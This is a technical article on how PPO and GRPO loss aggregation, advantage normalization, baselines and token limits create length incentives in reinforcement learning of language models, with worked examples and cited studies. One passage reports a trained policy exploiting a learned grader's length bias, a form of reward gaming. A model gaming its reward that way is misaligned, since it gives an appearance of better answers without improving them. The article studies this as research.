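# Length incentives that come from loss aggregation and advantage normalization, not from the reward

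## How a reward becomes an update to a language model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training, the model writes complete answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to fit chat assistants to human preferences and to improve models at mathematics and code when a program can check the result.

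Language models' answers often change length during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, and the model's answers grew longer during training, although its rewards depended only on correctness and format. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that some of this growth, which researchers have often read as a sign of developing reasoning, may come from the formula that converts rewards into parameter changes. Length can enter that formula at several points even when no reward depends on it, and finding those points requires following every step from reward to update.

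### Sampling and scoring a group

Given a prompt $q$ and the tokens already written, $o_{<t}$, a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ to each possible next token $o_t$. A response $o$ is one complete output, with a length of $|o|$ tokens. Generation stops when the model produces a special end token or reaches a token limit. The length isn't fixed in advance, so training can change it only by changing token probabilities.

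The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that the result of appending a token to a text is certain, unlike the result of an action in robotics. The standard theory therefore carries over exactly, and the model's own probabilities are the only thing to differentiate.

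For each prompt, the trainer samples a group of $G$ responses and scores each one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), used groups of 64, a limit of 1,024 tokens, and a trained reward model for scoring. Liu and colleagues used a simpler rule that gives 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

A small group with that 0/1 reward will serve as the running example. The model answers one prompt four times. Two responses are correct and two are wrong:

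| Response | Tokens | Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | correct | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B | 300 | correct | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| C | 100 | wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | 1,000 | wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5 if we divide the sum of squared deviations by $G$, as Shen and colleagues do. Dividing by $G-1$ would give about 0.58 and scaled values of ±0.87. The last two columns show two versions of the advantage, which is a response's reward relative to a baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one less likely.

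### The policy gradient and its baseline

Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}[R(o)]$. The parameters affect this quantity through the probabilities of the responses, and the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$ turns its gradient into an average that one can estimate from samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(o) \sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}) \right]$$

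This is the policy gradient, and its sampling estimate is called REINFORCE. Each term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid \cdot)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes one token more likely in its context. The reward sets how far to go in that direction. When the only reward arrives at the end of the response, every token's term is multiplied by the same number.

The inner sum has one term per token, and the derivation never divides by length. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) derives the plain sum for a general decision process, but its version for language models includes a factor of $1/|o|$ that no step of the derivation produces.

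Raw rewards make a noisy signal. In the example group they would give the two wrong responses a multiplier of zero, and the update would learn nothing from them directly. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward fixes this, and for a constant $b$ the expected gradient stays the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) \big] = b \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o \mid q)} = b \sum_o \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$$

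$$= b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Subtracting the same baseline from every response's reward doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. A sensible baseline does reduce the variance of the estimate.

The proof requires moving $b$ outside the sum over responses. The baseline can therefore vary with the prompt and, in the token-by-token version, with the text written so far, but not with the response or token being sampled. A factor such as $b/|o|$ depends on the response's length, so it must stay inside the sum, and the terms don't necessarily cancel.

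Strictly, the group mean breaks this condition too, because each response's own reward is part of it. The damage is harmless. For any response $i$,

$$r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r}) = \frac{G-1}{G}\left( r_i - \text{mean of the other rewards} \right)$$

and the mean of the other rewards is a legitimate baseline. For response A the others average 1/3, the difference is 2/3, and three quarters of that is the 0.5 in the table. Using the full group mean therefore shrinks the expected gradient by a fixed factor and leaves its direction alone. Liu and colleagues make the same point when they call their estimator equivalent, up to scaling, to REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, the method that uses the other responses' mean. Division by the group's standard deviation is a different matter, since that number varies from prompt to prompt with the rewards the model happens to get.

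### PPO and GRPO in one notation

Generating responses is expensive, and trainers often take several parameter steps on one batch. After the first step the current model $\pi_\theta$ no longer matches the model $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that wrote the responses. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for robotics and video games, handles the mismatch with a probability ratio for each token:

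$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as training proceeds. PPO removes the incentive to push it outside the interval from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. In the original experiments on seven simulated robotics tasks, the average score was 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without the limit, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

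PPO and GRPO both fit the following surrogate, a stand-in objective whose gradient supplies the update:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \min\Big( \rho_{i,t} A_{i,t},\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_{i,t} \Big) \right]$$

Here $A_{i,t}$ is the advantage of token $t$ in response $i$, and $N_i$ is whatever number the trainer divides that response's token losses by. The $\text{clip}$ function replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint.

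For PPO, the advantage comes from a value network, a further model that predicts future reward from the text so far. Papers define $N_i$ for PPO differently. Schulman and colleagues ran their simulations in segments of a fixed number of steps and averaged over all steps, so the denominator was constant. Responses vary in length, so applying the formula to language models requires choosing a denominator. Liu and colleagues write PPO for language models as a plain sum, with $N_i = 1$, while *DeepSeekMath* uses $N_i = |o_i|$. Both papers call their objective PPO, but the two objectives differ by a factor of the response length, which is the factor that matters for length incentives.

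GRPO does away with the value network. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons: the network is typically about as large as the model it serves, and a reward that arrives only on the last token makes it hard to train one that is accurate at every token. The group takes over its job:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}, \qquad N_i = |o_i|$$

GRPO computes a response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of the response carries that same advantage. The objective then averages the token losses within each response, which divides their sum by the response's length, before averaging over responses. Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation and by the length, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. Other trainers divide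 the summed token losses by the total number of tokens in the group or by a constant.

Differentiating the surrogate gives back a sum of log-probability gradients, each with its own multiplier:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{i,t} w_{i,t}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t}) \right], \qquad w_{i,t} = \frac{c_{i,t}\, \rho_{i,t}\, A_{i,t}}{G\, N_i}$$

The multiplier $w_{i,t}$ is the token's effective weight. The switch $c_{i,t}$, in the notation of Wang and colleagues, is 0 when clipping removes the token's gradient and 1 otherwise. Clipping removes the gradient when the advantage is positive and the ratio is above $1+\varepsilon$, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below $1-\varepsilon$. A token whose ratio has moved in the wrong direction for its advantage keeps its gradient, so the update can still correct it.

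At the first step after sampling, all ratios in the example group are 1 and all switches are on, so a token in response A has the GRPO weight $1/(4 \times 300)$, or 1/1,200. The optimizer adds up the weighted directions over all tokens and prompts in the batch and moves the parameters a small distance in the resulting direction. *DeepSeekMath* used a learning rate of one millionth and took only one step per batch of responses, so the ratios were always 1 and the clip had no effect.

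### Where length and standard deviations enter

Many runs also penalize the model for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure drift, and where it is applied matters for length. In PPO as *DeepSeekMath* describes it, each token's reward includes the term $-\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. A response of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 such terms, each negative or zero in expectation over the next token. GRPO moves the penalty from the reward to the loss, where it is also divided by $|o_i|$. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty for rule-based rewards because a checker, unlike a trained reward model, does not become unreliable when the model's outputs change.

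PPO's value network adds another dependence on position. Trainers usually combine its predictions by Generalized Advantage Estimation, a weighted sum of prediction errors over the remaining tokens. A reward on the last token contributes to the advantage of a token $k$ places earlier with weight $(\gamma\lambda)^k$, where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are settings between 0 and 1. This weight does not decay if both equal 1, but if their product is 0.95, it falls to about 0.6% over 100 tokens, and the advantages of earlier tokens depend mainly on the value network's estimates. Shen and colleagues report that several implementations keep $\gamma$ slightly below 1 in this step to control variance on long sequences.

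*DeepSeekMath* also tests GRPO with process rewards, which score each reasoning step instead of only the final answer. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores of all steps that end at or after that token, so the size of the advantage depends partly on how many steps remain.

The operations sort by the stage of the calculation at which they act:

| Stage | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
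| Reward processing | Per-token KL penalties accumulate over the response | With process rewards, normalized step scores accumulate |
| Advantage scaling | Final reward decays with distance from the end if $\gamma\lambda < 1$ | Division by the group's standard deviation |
| Loss aggregation | $N_i = 1$ or $N_i = \lvert o_i \rvert$, depending on the author | $N_i = \lvert o_i \rvert$ |
| Ratio clipping | Drops single tokens, so the share of a response that still counts can vary | Same rule as PPO |

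A correctness reward can depend on length. If the token limit cuts a response off before the final answer, Liu and colleagues' rule gives it 0, however good the reasoning was up to that point. This length incentive comes from the reward, even though none of the reward's components is named for length.

### What a reward log records

Training software logs summary statistics during a run. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists five for the GRPO trainer in TRL, a widely used open-source library: average response length, the reward from each reward function, the average total reward, the average standard deviation of rewards within groups, and the KL divergence. The training library Swift adds the lengths of the shortest and longest responses and the share of responses cut off by the length limit. It also records how many samples came from groups with identical rewards,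 which produce no advantage, and how often the ratio clip takes effect. The metrics function in AgentScope's *trinity.trainer.verl.utils module* reports the mean, maximum and minimum of rewards and of advantages over a batch.

These are raw reward components and batch statistics. The five numbers in the TRL list do not include the effective weight of a token, and it cannot be calculated from them. The denominator $N_i$ depends on the loss settings. In the source code of verl, another training library, the aggregation rule is an argument of the policy-loss function, separate from anything that computes a reward. To calculate the weights, an auditor needs that setting and the reward and length of each response.

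Averages and extremes logged for a group don't show whether the update makes a long response more or less likely. For the example group, the log would record a mean reward of 0.5, a reward standard deviation of 0.5, a mean length of 425 tokens, a shortest response of 100 and a longest of 1,000. All five values would be the same if the correct responses had been the ones with 100 and 1,000 tokens and the wrong ones had 300 each. But the update would then raise the probability of the 1,000-token response, whereas in the original group it lowers it because the response has a negative advantage.

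## What a length incentive outside the reward is, and how to measure it

A trainer that divides each response's loss by its length multiplies every token gradient in that response by the same extra factor. The update then follows the gradient of a different quantity's expected value rather than that of the expected reward. We can write down this quantity and check whether it is larger for long or short responses.

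### The implied reward

Let $w(o)$ be the factor, and let $S(o) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ be the response's score, the sum of its token gradients. Take any number $f(o)$ that depends on the response but not directly on the parameters. The identity behind the policy gradient gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[f(o)] = \sum_o f(o)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \mathbb{E}[f(o)\, S(o)]$$

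Now put $f = w(R - b)$ and treat the baseline $b$ as a fixed number, as trainers do when they compute an update:

$$\mathbb{E}[w(R-b)S] = \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[w(R-b)] = \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[wR] - b\, \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[w]$$

The left side is the average on-policy update, which comes from responses the current model wrote. The middle expression shows that an unweighted run would make the same average update if its checker returned $w(R-b)$, the run's implied reward, instead of $R$. With division by length, the implied reward is $(R-b)/|o|$, so shorter correct answers get a larger reward and longer wrong answers get a smaller penalty.

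The last term, $b\,\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[w]$, is the baseline's contribution to the update. If $w$ is 1 for every response, $\mathbb{E}[w]$ cannot change and the term vanishes, as it does for any ordinary baseline. If $w = 1/|o|$, $\mathbb{E}[w]$ is the average inverse length. Training can change that average by making responses longer or shorter, so the term does not generally vanish.

*Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) derives this decomposition for agents that attempt each task only once, with the mean reward of a batch of different tasks as the baseline. Predicting rewards more accurately does not correct the update's direction. In a small simulated task with paths of different lengths, Schwab replaced the batch mean with the exact expected reward for each type of request, and the initial update still pointed away from the true gradient.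 The cosine between the update and the true gradient was about −0.147 with either baseline.

Using the group mean as baseline shrinks the weighted update by the same fixed factor as the unweighted one. With $\bar{R}$ for the mean reward of $G$ independent responses,

$$\mathbb{E}[w_i (R_i - \bar{R}) S_i] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right)\big( \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[wR] - \mathbb{E}[R]\, \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[w] \big)$$

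The implied reward describes only a single update, because the mean reward changes as the model improves and $b$ changes with it. Schwab proves that, in general, no fixed function has a gradient equal to the length-weighted update at every setting of the parameters. For one prompt with freely adjustable probabilities, such a function exists only when differences in weight between responses are proportional to differences in reward, or when either the weight or the reward is the same for every response. Using the baseline $\mathbb{E}[wR]/\mathbb{E}[w]$ instead gives the update a fixed target, which is the average reward with each response counted in proportion to its weight. This target can still differ from the success rate.

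Length weights don't distort every objective. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, studies a regression loss that penalizes the squared error between a response's log-probability ratio and a target value. Weighting by inverse length makes a 100-token response contribute ten times as much loss as a 1,000-token response with the same error, but a policy with zero loss still has zero loss under any positive weights. With this loss, the weights matter only when the model can't fit every response and has to trade errors off. A policy gradient has no zero-error point for each response, so length weights directly change what it optimizes.

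### Length pressure in the four-response example

Consider again the prompt with four responses, and suppose that the model gives each of them probability 1/4 and could produce nothing else. Suppose also that training can adjust the four probabilities separately. Write $L_i$ for the length of response $i$, $f_i$ for its implied reward and $\bar{f}$ for the mean implied reward. Schwab gives the natural-gradient step, in which the size of a step is the change in probabilities and not the change in parameters:

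$$\Delta p_i = \eta\, p_i (f_i - \bar{f})$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. A response gains probability if its implied reward is above average. The change in mean length follows at once:

$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_i L_i\, \Delta p_i = \eta \sum_i p_i L_i (f_i - \bar{f}) = \eta\, \text{Cov}(L, f)$$

To first order, mean length changes in proportion to the covariance of length with the implied reward. An ordinary gradient step on the model's logits (the unnormalized log-probabilities) gives a quarter of this value when there are four equally likely responses, so the sign is the same. When the probabilities are unequal, the signs can differ.

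| Response | Tokens | Implied reward, equal weights | Implied reward × 1,000, weight 1/length | Same, minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 300 | +0.5 | +1.67 | +2.21 |
| B (correct) | 300 | +0.5 | +1.67 | +2.21 |
| C (wrong) | 100 | −0.5 | −5.00 | −4.46 |
| D (wrong) | 1,000 | −0.5 | −0.50 | +0.04 |

With equal weights, the covariance is $(150 + 150 - 50 - 500)/4 = -62.5$, and responses get shorter. With 1/length weights, it is +0.23, and they get longer, although the responses and rewards are identical in both cases. The 1/length weights also slightly raise the probability of response D, which is wrong and has a negative advantage. This happens because the four probabilities must add up to 1, and the update lowers C's probability so much that D's rises. With equal weights, D loses probability.

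The first covariance is in units of tokens times reward and the second is in units of reward, so only their signs can be compared directly. To compare their sizes, one can divide each by the gain in expected reward from the same step. Each percentage point gained in success rate then comes with 2.5 fewer tokens under equal weights and about 2.1 more tokens under 1/length weights. Dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation of 0.5 would double both covariances without changing their signs.

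The baseline accounts for the reversal. Setting $b$ to 0 leaves the equal-weight covariance at −62.5 but moves the 1/length covariance from +0.23 to −0.21. The baseline contributes $-b\,\text{Cov}(L, 1/L)$ to the pressure. Inverse length falls as length rises, so $\text{Cov}(L, 1/L)$ is negative and a positive baseline always adds a push towards longer responses.

The reversal also shows in how each rule compares correct and wrong responses. With the mean reward as baseline, the equal-weight pressure is $\text{Cov}(L, R)$, whose sign depends on average lengths, which are 300 tokens for the correct responses and 550 for the wrong ones. The 1/length pressure is $-\mathbb{E}[L]\,\text{Cov}(1/L, R)$, whose sign depends on average inverse lengths. For the wrong responses that average is 0.0055, the inverse of about 182 tokens. A single 100-token wrong response is enough to make the wrong responses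 shorter than the correct ones by this measure.

The figures in this example are calculated for an invented group, not measured. In a real network, responses share parameters, so an update that makes the opening of response A more likely also affects every response with a similar opening, including responses to other prompts. The exact first-order change in mean length for an update $g$ is $\eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[L] \cdot g$, which reduces to the covariance only when each response's probability can be adjusted separately. An optimizer with momentum may also move in a direction other than $g$.

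These conditions can change conclusions. Schwab gives an example with one failure of 100 steps (probability 0.1), a success of 1 step (0.1) and a success of 100 steps (0.8). An ordinary gradient step with 1/length weights raises the probability of failure, because the short success gains so much at the expense of the long one. A natural-gradient step with full control over the probabilities can never lower the success rate when rewards are 0 or 1. In Schwab's simulated task with shared parameters, the length-normalized runs had lost 0.0036 of expected reward on average after 512 attempts, while the unnormalized runs had gained 0.0213. After 8,192 attempts, the length-normalized runs were ahead, at 0.971 against 0.955. A first-order calculation can therefore predict the next small step correctly but the end of a run poorly.

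Calculations of the expected update have predicted how a real language model trains in at least one controlled setting. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer four-option prompts with a single letter, so they could read all four probabilities exactly. They had formulas for the end point of 12 runs, and all 12 converged to it, with absolute errors that summed to at most 0.018 over the four options. Because every answer was one letter long, the experiment did not test predictions about length.

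### Which operations have an implied reward

The derivation assumes that the factor $w$ depends only on the prompt and the response. Some normalizations don't meet that condition, and the operations in a training run fall into three kinds.

An operation is equivalent to a reward on single responses if its factor depends only on the response. The main case is division by the response's length, which can favour shorter or longer responses depending on which ones earn rewards. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a perception model whose outputs get longer as it reports more objects. Early in training, short outputs had positive advantages more often, and the paper attributes a push towards reporting fewer objects to this pattern combined with 1/length weights. By the covariance formula, however, a reward that favours short outputs would also shorten them under equal weights, so the 1/length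 weights can explain only the difference between their effect and that of equal weights.

Other operations only reweight prompts. If the factor is the same for every response to a prompt and doesn't depend on which responses the model samples, the baseline still cancels within the prompt. The total length pressure is then a weighted sum of the prompts' covariances, and reweighting can change its sign. Suppose length and reward have a covariance of −10 on an easy prompt and +5 on a hard one. Responses get shorter overall if the prompts have equal weight, but longer if the hard prompt has three times the weight.

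Dividing by the true standard deviation of a prompt's rewards would be such an operation. With 0/1 rewards, this amounts to training on an arcsine function of the success rate, as covered in the section on standard deviations. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that as the group size $G$ grows, GRPO's update for a single prompt approaches the policy-gradient direction divided by that standard deviation, with a remaining error of order $1/G$.

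The remaining operations are equivalent to neither, because their factor depends on the other samples or on the old policy. Token-mean aggregation gives each token of response A a weight of 1/1,700 in the example group, before the advantage. In a group of four 300-token responses the weight would be 1/1,200, although A and its reward are the same. One can average over all the groups in which A might appear and obtain a single number for it, but that number changes whenever the model's other responses change. Ratio clipping depends on how far the current model has moved from the one that wrote the responses. (Dong and colleagues' name for a related idea is objective-level hacking, which comes up again with clipping.)

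| Operation | Equivalent to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by a constant | A change of learning rate | Same factor for everything |
| Dividing by the response's length | A reward on single responses | Factor depends on the response |
| Dividing by the prompt's true standard deviation | New prompt weights | Factor depends on the prompt |
| Dividing by the sampled group's standard deviation | Neither; close to new prompt weights in large groups | Factor depends on the other samples |
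| Dividing by the tokens in the group or batch | Neither | Factor depends on the other samples' lengths |
| Whitening over a batch | Neither | Mean and deviation depend on the batch |
| Ratio clipping | Neither | Factor depends on the old policy |

Dependence on other samples can change a training objective a great deal, as Gao and colleagues show for rewards that depend on the group. Some trainers add a bonus when a response differs from its groupmates. The group's mean reward then depends on the response too, and subtracting it changes the average update. In a group of $G$ responses, GRPO weights a response's effect on each groupmate's reward by $-1/(G-1)$, while the true gradient weights it by +1. A bonus for differing from groupmates therefore gets none of its correct weight in groups of two, a third in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight. For some of these rewards, the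 update is not the gradient of any objective.

Suppose a trainer gives each response a bonus equal to the share of other responses in its group that are longer, with ties counting half. The bonuses in a group always add up to the same total, so shortening every response gains nothing for the group. By Gao and colleagues' formula, the bonus contributes nothing to the true gradient, yet GRPO trains on it with a weight of $G/(G-1)$, or 4/3 in a group of four.

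### Length incentives that belong to the reward

The same covariance separates reward-induced length incentives from optimizer-induced ones. With every factor $w$ set to 1 and the rewards unchanged, any remaining covariance between length and reward is a reward-induced incentive. The optimizer-induced incentive is the change in length pressure, measured on a common scale, when the actual factors are restored. Several familiar causes of length change are reward-induced by this definition, though some are harder to see in a reward log than others.

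The plainest length incentive is an explicit length penalty in the reward. *OrderGrad* (2026) uses a GRPO baseline with a reward of correctness minus $0.2\,L/L_{\max}$, where $L_{\max}$ is 3,072 tokens, and reports that this baseline performed poorly and its outputs collapsed. A penalty of $k$ per token contributes exactly $-k\,\text{Var}(L)$ to the equal-weight pressure, so it shortens responses whether or not the short ones are correct. In the four-response example, *OrderGrad*'s penalty would move the covariance from −62.5 to about −70.1. *LEAD* (2026) writes such rewards as a weighted sum of a correctness term and a length term, which standard GRPO adds together before it normalizes. Logging the two terms separately makes the incentive visible.

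*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin et al., 2026) similarly divides the causes of length change into the reward and a preference embedded in the loss function. The reward in their runs includes a logged length term. For text models, this term is zero up to 28,672 tokens, then falls steadily to −0.3 at the limit of 32,768. They kept the reward the same while varying the loss, so the term doesn't explain the differences they found between losses, but mean length in any single run reflects both causes.

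A learned grader can favour certain lengths without any separate length term. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found that one model that scores responses gave lower scores to longer responses, even among those with the same outcome. For correct responses, the mean score fell from 0.92 for the shortest to 0.61 for the longest that ended before the token limit. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between score and length was −0.43.

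The researchers then trained on these scores with four strengths of length correction. From the weakest correction to the strongest, response length changed by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. They took neither shorter nor longer responses as a sign of better answers, because in both cases the policy exploited the score's remaining dependence on length. The incentive is in $R$, not in $w$, even though the log of such a run would contain one score with no reference to length.

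Longer answers can also get higher reward because a task needs more reasoning. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a vision-language model with Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a GRPO variant that clips whole responses instead of tokens. Response length collapsed when they trained on ViRL39K, a set of visual science and general questions, and grew when they added mathematics problems. They attribute the growth to the more complex reasoning that mathematics requires. The loss function was the same in both runs, so the opposite trends come from the data. The comparison can't show how much the loss function contributed on either data set.

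A group-based method responds to the covariance between reward and length, which is different from the easily measured gap in length between correct and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and its correct ones 4,965. They suggest that hard questions need longer answers and also produce more errors. If that were the whole explanation, correct and wrong answers to the same question could have equal lengths, and a baseline specific to each prompt would leave no length pressure from the reward. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tracked the normalized length gap during training and found that, under GRPO's sequence-mean aggregation, wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base were typically much longer than correct ones. Measuring the length pressure behind such a gap requires computing the covariance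 within each prompt and then averaging across prompts.

A length incentive can also arise between the reward and the loss. *Cliff* (2026) uses a second model to find the first mistake in a wrong answer, and gives the correct steps before it a different advantage from the steps after it. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much positive advantage the correct steps receive. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 1,506 tokens with $\lambda = 0$ and 1,959 with $\lambda = 1$, while average accuracy fell from 65.7% to 64.0%. The paper attributes the extra length to an incentive to extend the correct part of the answer. This incentive would not appear in a log that recorded only final correctness. The simple form of the implied reward doesn't cover it either, because different tokens of one response have different factors.

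### The token limit as a test case

Answers cut off by the token limit are harder to classify under the definition, because length affects their reward even though no reward component explicitly includes it.

Suppose response D scored 0 because a 1,000-token limit cut it off, and that with a higher limit it would have finished at 1,200 tokens with the correct answer. The equal-weight covariance is −62.5 under the lower limit. Under the higher limit, three of the four responses are correct, the mean length is 475 tokens, and the covariance is +93.75. Every factor $w$ is 1 in both calculations. The limit changes the reward that a long response receives, so the incentive is reward-induced, acts through the environment, and would also be present in a run with no length normalization.

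In real data, the association between length and accuracy can be large. In 16,384 responses examined in *Unlocking the Critic*, accuracy fell from 0.92 in the shortest tenth to 0.14 among responses at the length limit. Truncation may not explain the whole drop, since hard problems lead to both long answers and wrong ones. Measuring how much the limit contributes would require letting the truncated responses continue and scoring them again.

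The optimizer contributes to the length pressure once the trainer treats truncated responses differently in the loss. Dropping D from the loss sets its factor to 0. Because that factor depends only on the response, the operation has an implied reward, which is +0.5 for A and B, −0.5 for C and 0 for D if the baseline stays at 0.5. The covariance changes from −62.5 to +9.4, so the length pressure changes sign even though the logged rewards stay the same.

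A PPO trainer can also treat a truncated response as unfinished and use the value network's prediction at the cut-off in place of the missing future reward, as Shen and colleagues describe. The logged reward is still 0, but the response's advantage now depends on the value network's prediction for an answer of that length.

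## Dividing each response's loss by its length

Liu and colleagues argue that dividing each response's loss by its length, as GRPO does, makes answers longer during training, especially wrong ones, without making them better. Several later papers repeat the argument, including *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. The argument is a good reason to expect correct answers to get shorter and wrong answers to get longer. Whether answers get longer on average depends on how the lengths of correct and wrong answers are distributed, which the argument does not specify.

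### The argument step by step

Liu and colleagues take the policy gradient as their standard, because it adds up the token gradients of a response without dividing by length. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Every token in a response has the same advantage, because the only reward is for the final answer.
2. GRPO divides that advantage by the response's length, so a token in a short response gets a larger update than a token in a long one.
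3. Correct responses have positive advantages. The short ones gain most per token, and the model comes to prefer brevity among its correct answers.
4. Wrong responses have negative advantages. The long ones lose least per token, and the model comes to prefer length among its wrong answers.
5. Some of the growth in response length may therefore come from the loss.

The four-response group shows the size of the effect. With GRPO's advantages of +1 and −1, the weights at the first step after sampling are:

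| Response | Tokens | Weight of each token | Total weight of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 300 | +1/1,200 | +1/4 |
| B (correct) | 300 | +1/1,200 | +1/4 |
| C (wrong) | 100 | −1/400 | −1/4 |
| D (wrong) | 1,000 | −1/4,000 | −1/4 |

GRPO penalizes each token of C ten times as hard as each token of D, although both answers are wrong and got a reward of 0.

Each token of D has less weight than each token of C, but the two responses have the same total weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) describes this as partly an advantage of GRPO, because the correct responses in a group always have the same total weight as the wrong ones, whatever their lengths. The paper also calls it a separate bias, because a response of 100 tokens counts as much as one of 1,000. So when Liu and colleagues write that GRPO penalizes long wrong answers less, they are comparing it with the policy gradient,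 which would give every token of C and D the same weight and D ten times C's total.

None of this affects a group whose responses are all correct or all wrong, because all its advantages are zero. Such groups are common. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets and got both correct and wrong answers for only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other.

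### Why the average length can go either way

To find the net effect over correct and wrong answers together, take one prompt with a 0/1 reward and the natural-gradient step used earlier, in which each response's probability can move separately. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer. Let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the mean lengths of correct and wrong responses, and $h_+$ and $h_-$ their mean inverse lengths.

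Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the implied reward under length division is $(1-p)/L$ for a correct response and $-p/L$ for a wrong one. Taking the covariance of length and implied reward among correct responses, and then among wrong ones, gives the change in each mean length:

$$\Delta m_+ = -\eta\,(1-p)\,(m_+ h_+ - 1), \qquad \Delta m_- = +\eta\, p\,(m_- h_- - 1)$$

The product $mh$ is 1 if all the responses in question have the same length and more than 1 if they don't. Correct responses therefore get shorter and wrong ones get longer whenever their lengths vary, as Liu and colleagues predict. With equal weights, the implied reward is the same for all correct responses and the same for all wrong ones, so neither mean length changes to first order.

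The average over all responses also depends on how many of them are correct. Adding up the parts gives

$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[L] = \Delta p\,(m_+ - m_-) + \eta\, p(1-p)\,(m_- h_- - m_+ h_+)$$

The term with $\Delta p$ comes from moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones. Equal weights produce only this term. The rest is what length division adds for a given gain in success rate. It makes responses longer if $m_- h_-$ is larger than $m_+ h_+$, that is, if wrong answers vary more in length, relative to their mean, than correct ones do.

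In the example group, both correct answers have 300 tokens, so $m_+ h_+ = 1$. The wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens, so $m_- h_- = 550 \times 0.0055 \approx 3.0$. In units of the step size, the shift towards correct answers changes the mean length by −0.28 and length division adds 0.51, which gives the +0.23 found earlier. If the two 300-token answers were wrong and the other two correct, both terms would change sign, and length division would make responses shorter.

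If correctness is independent of length, correct and wrong answers have the same length distribution, and both terms are zero. Correct answers still get shorter and wrong ones longer, but their effects on the average length cancel in expectation. A single group can still push the average up or down.

The general argument for longer responses therefore depends on wrong answers varying more in length than correct answers to the same prompt. This seems plausible for a model that sometimes guesses immediately and sometimes keeps writing until the token limit, but it has to be measured for each model and data set. It isn't enough for wrong answers to be longer on average, because under either rule that alone would make responses shorter as the success rate rises.

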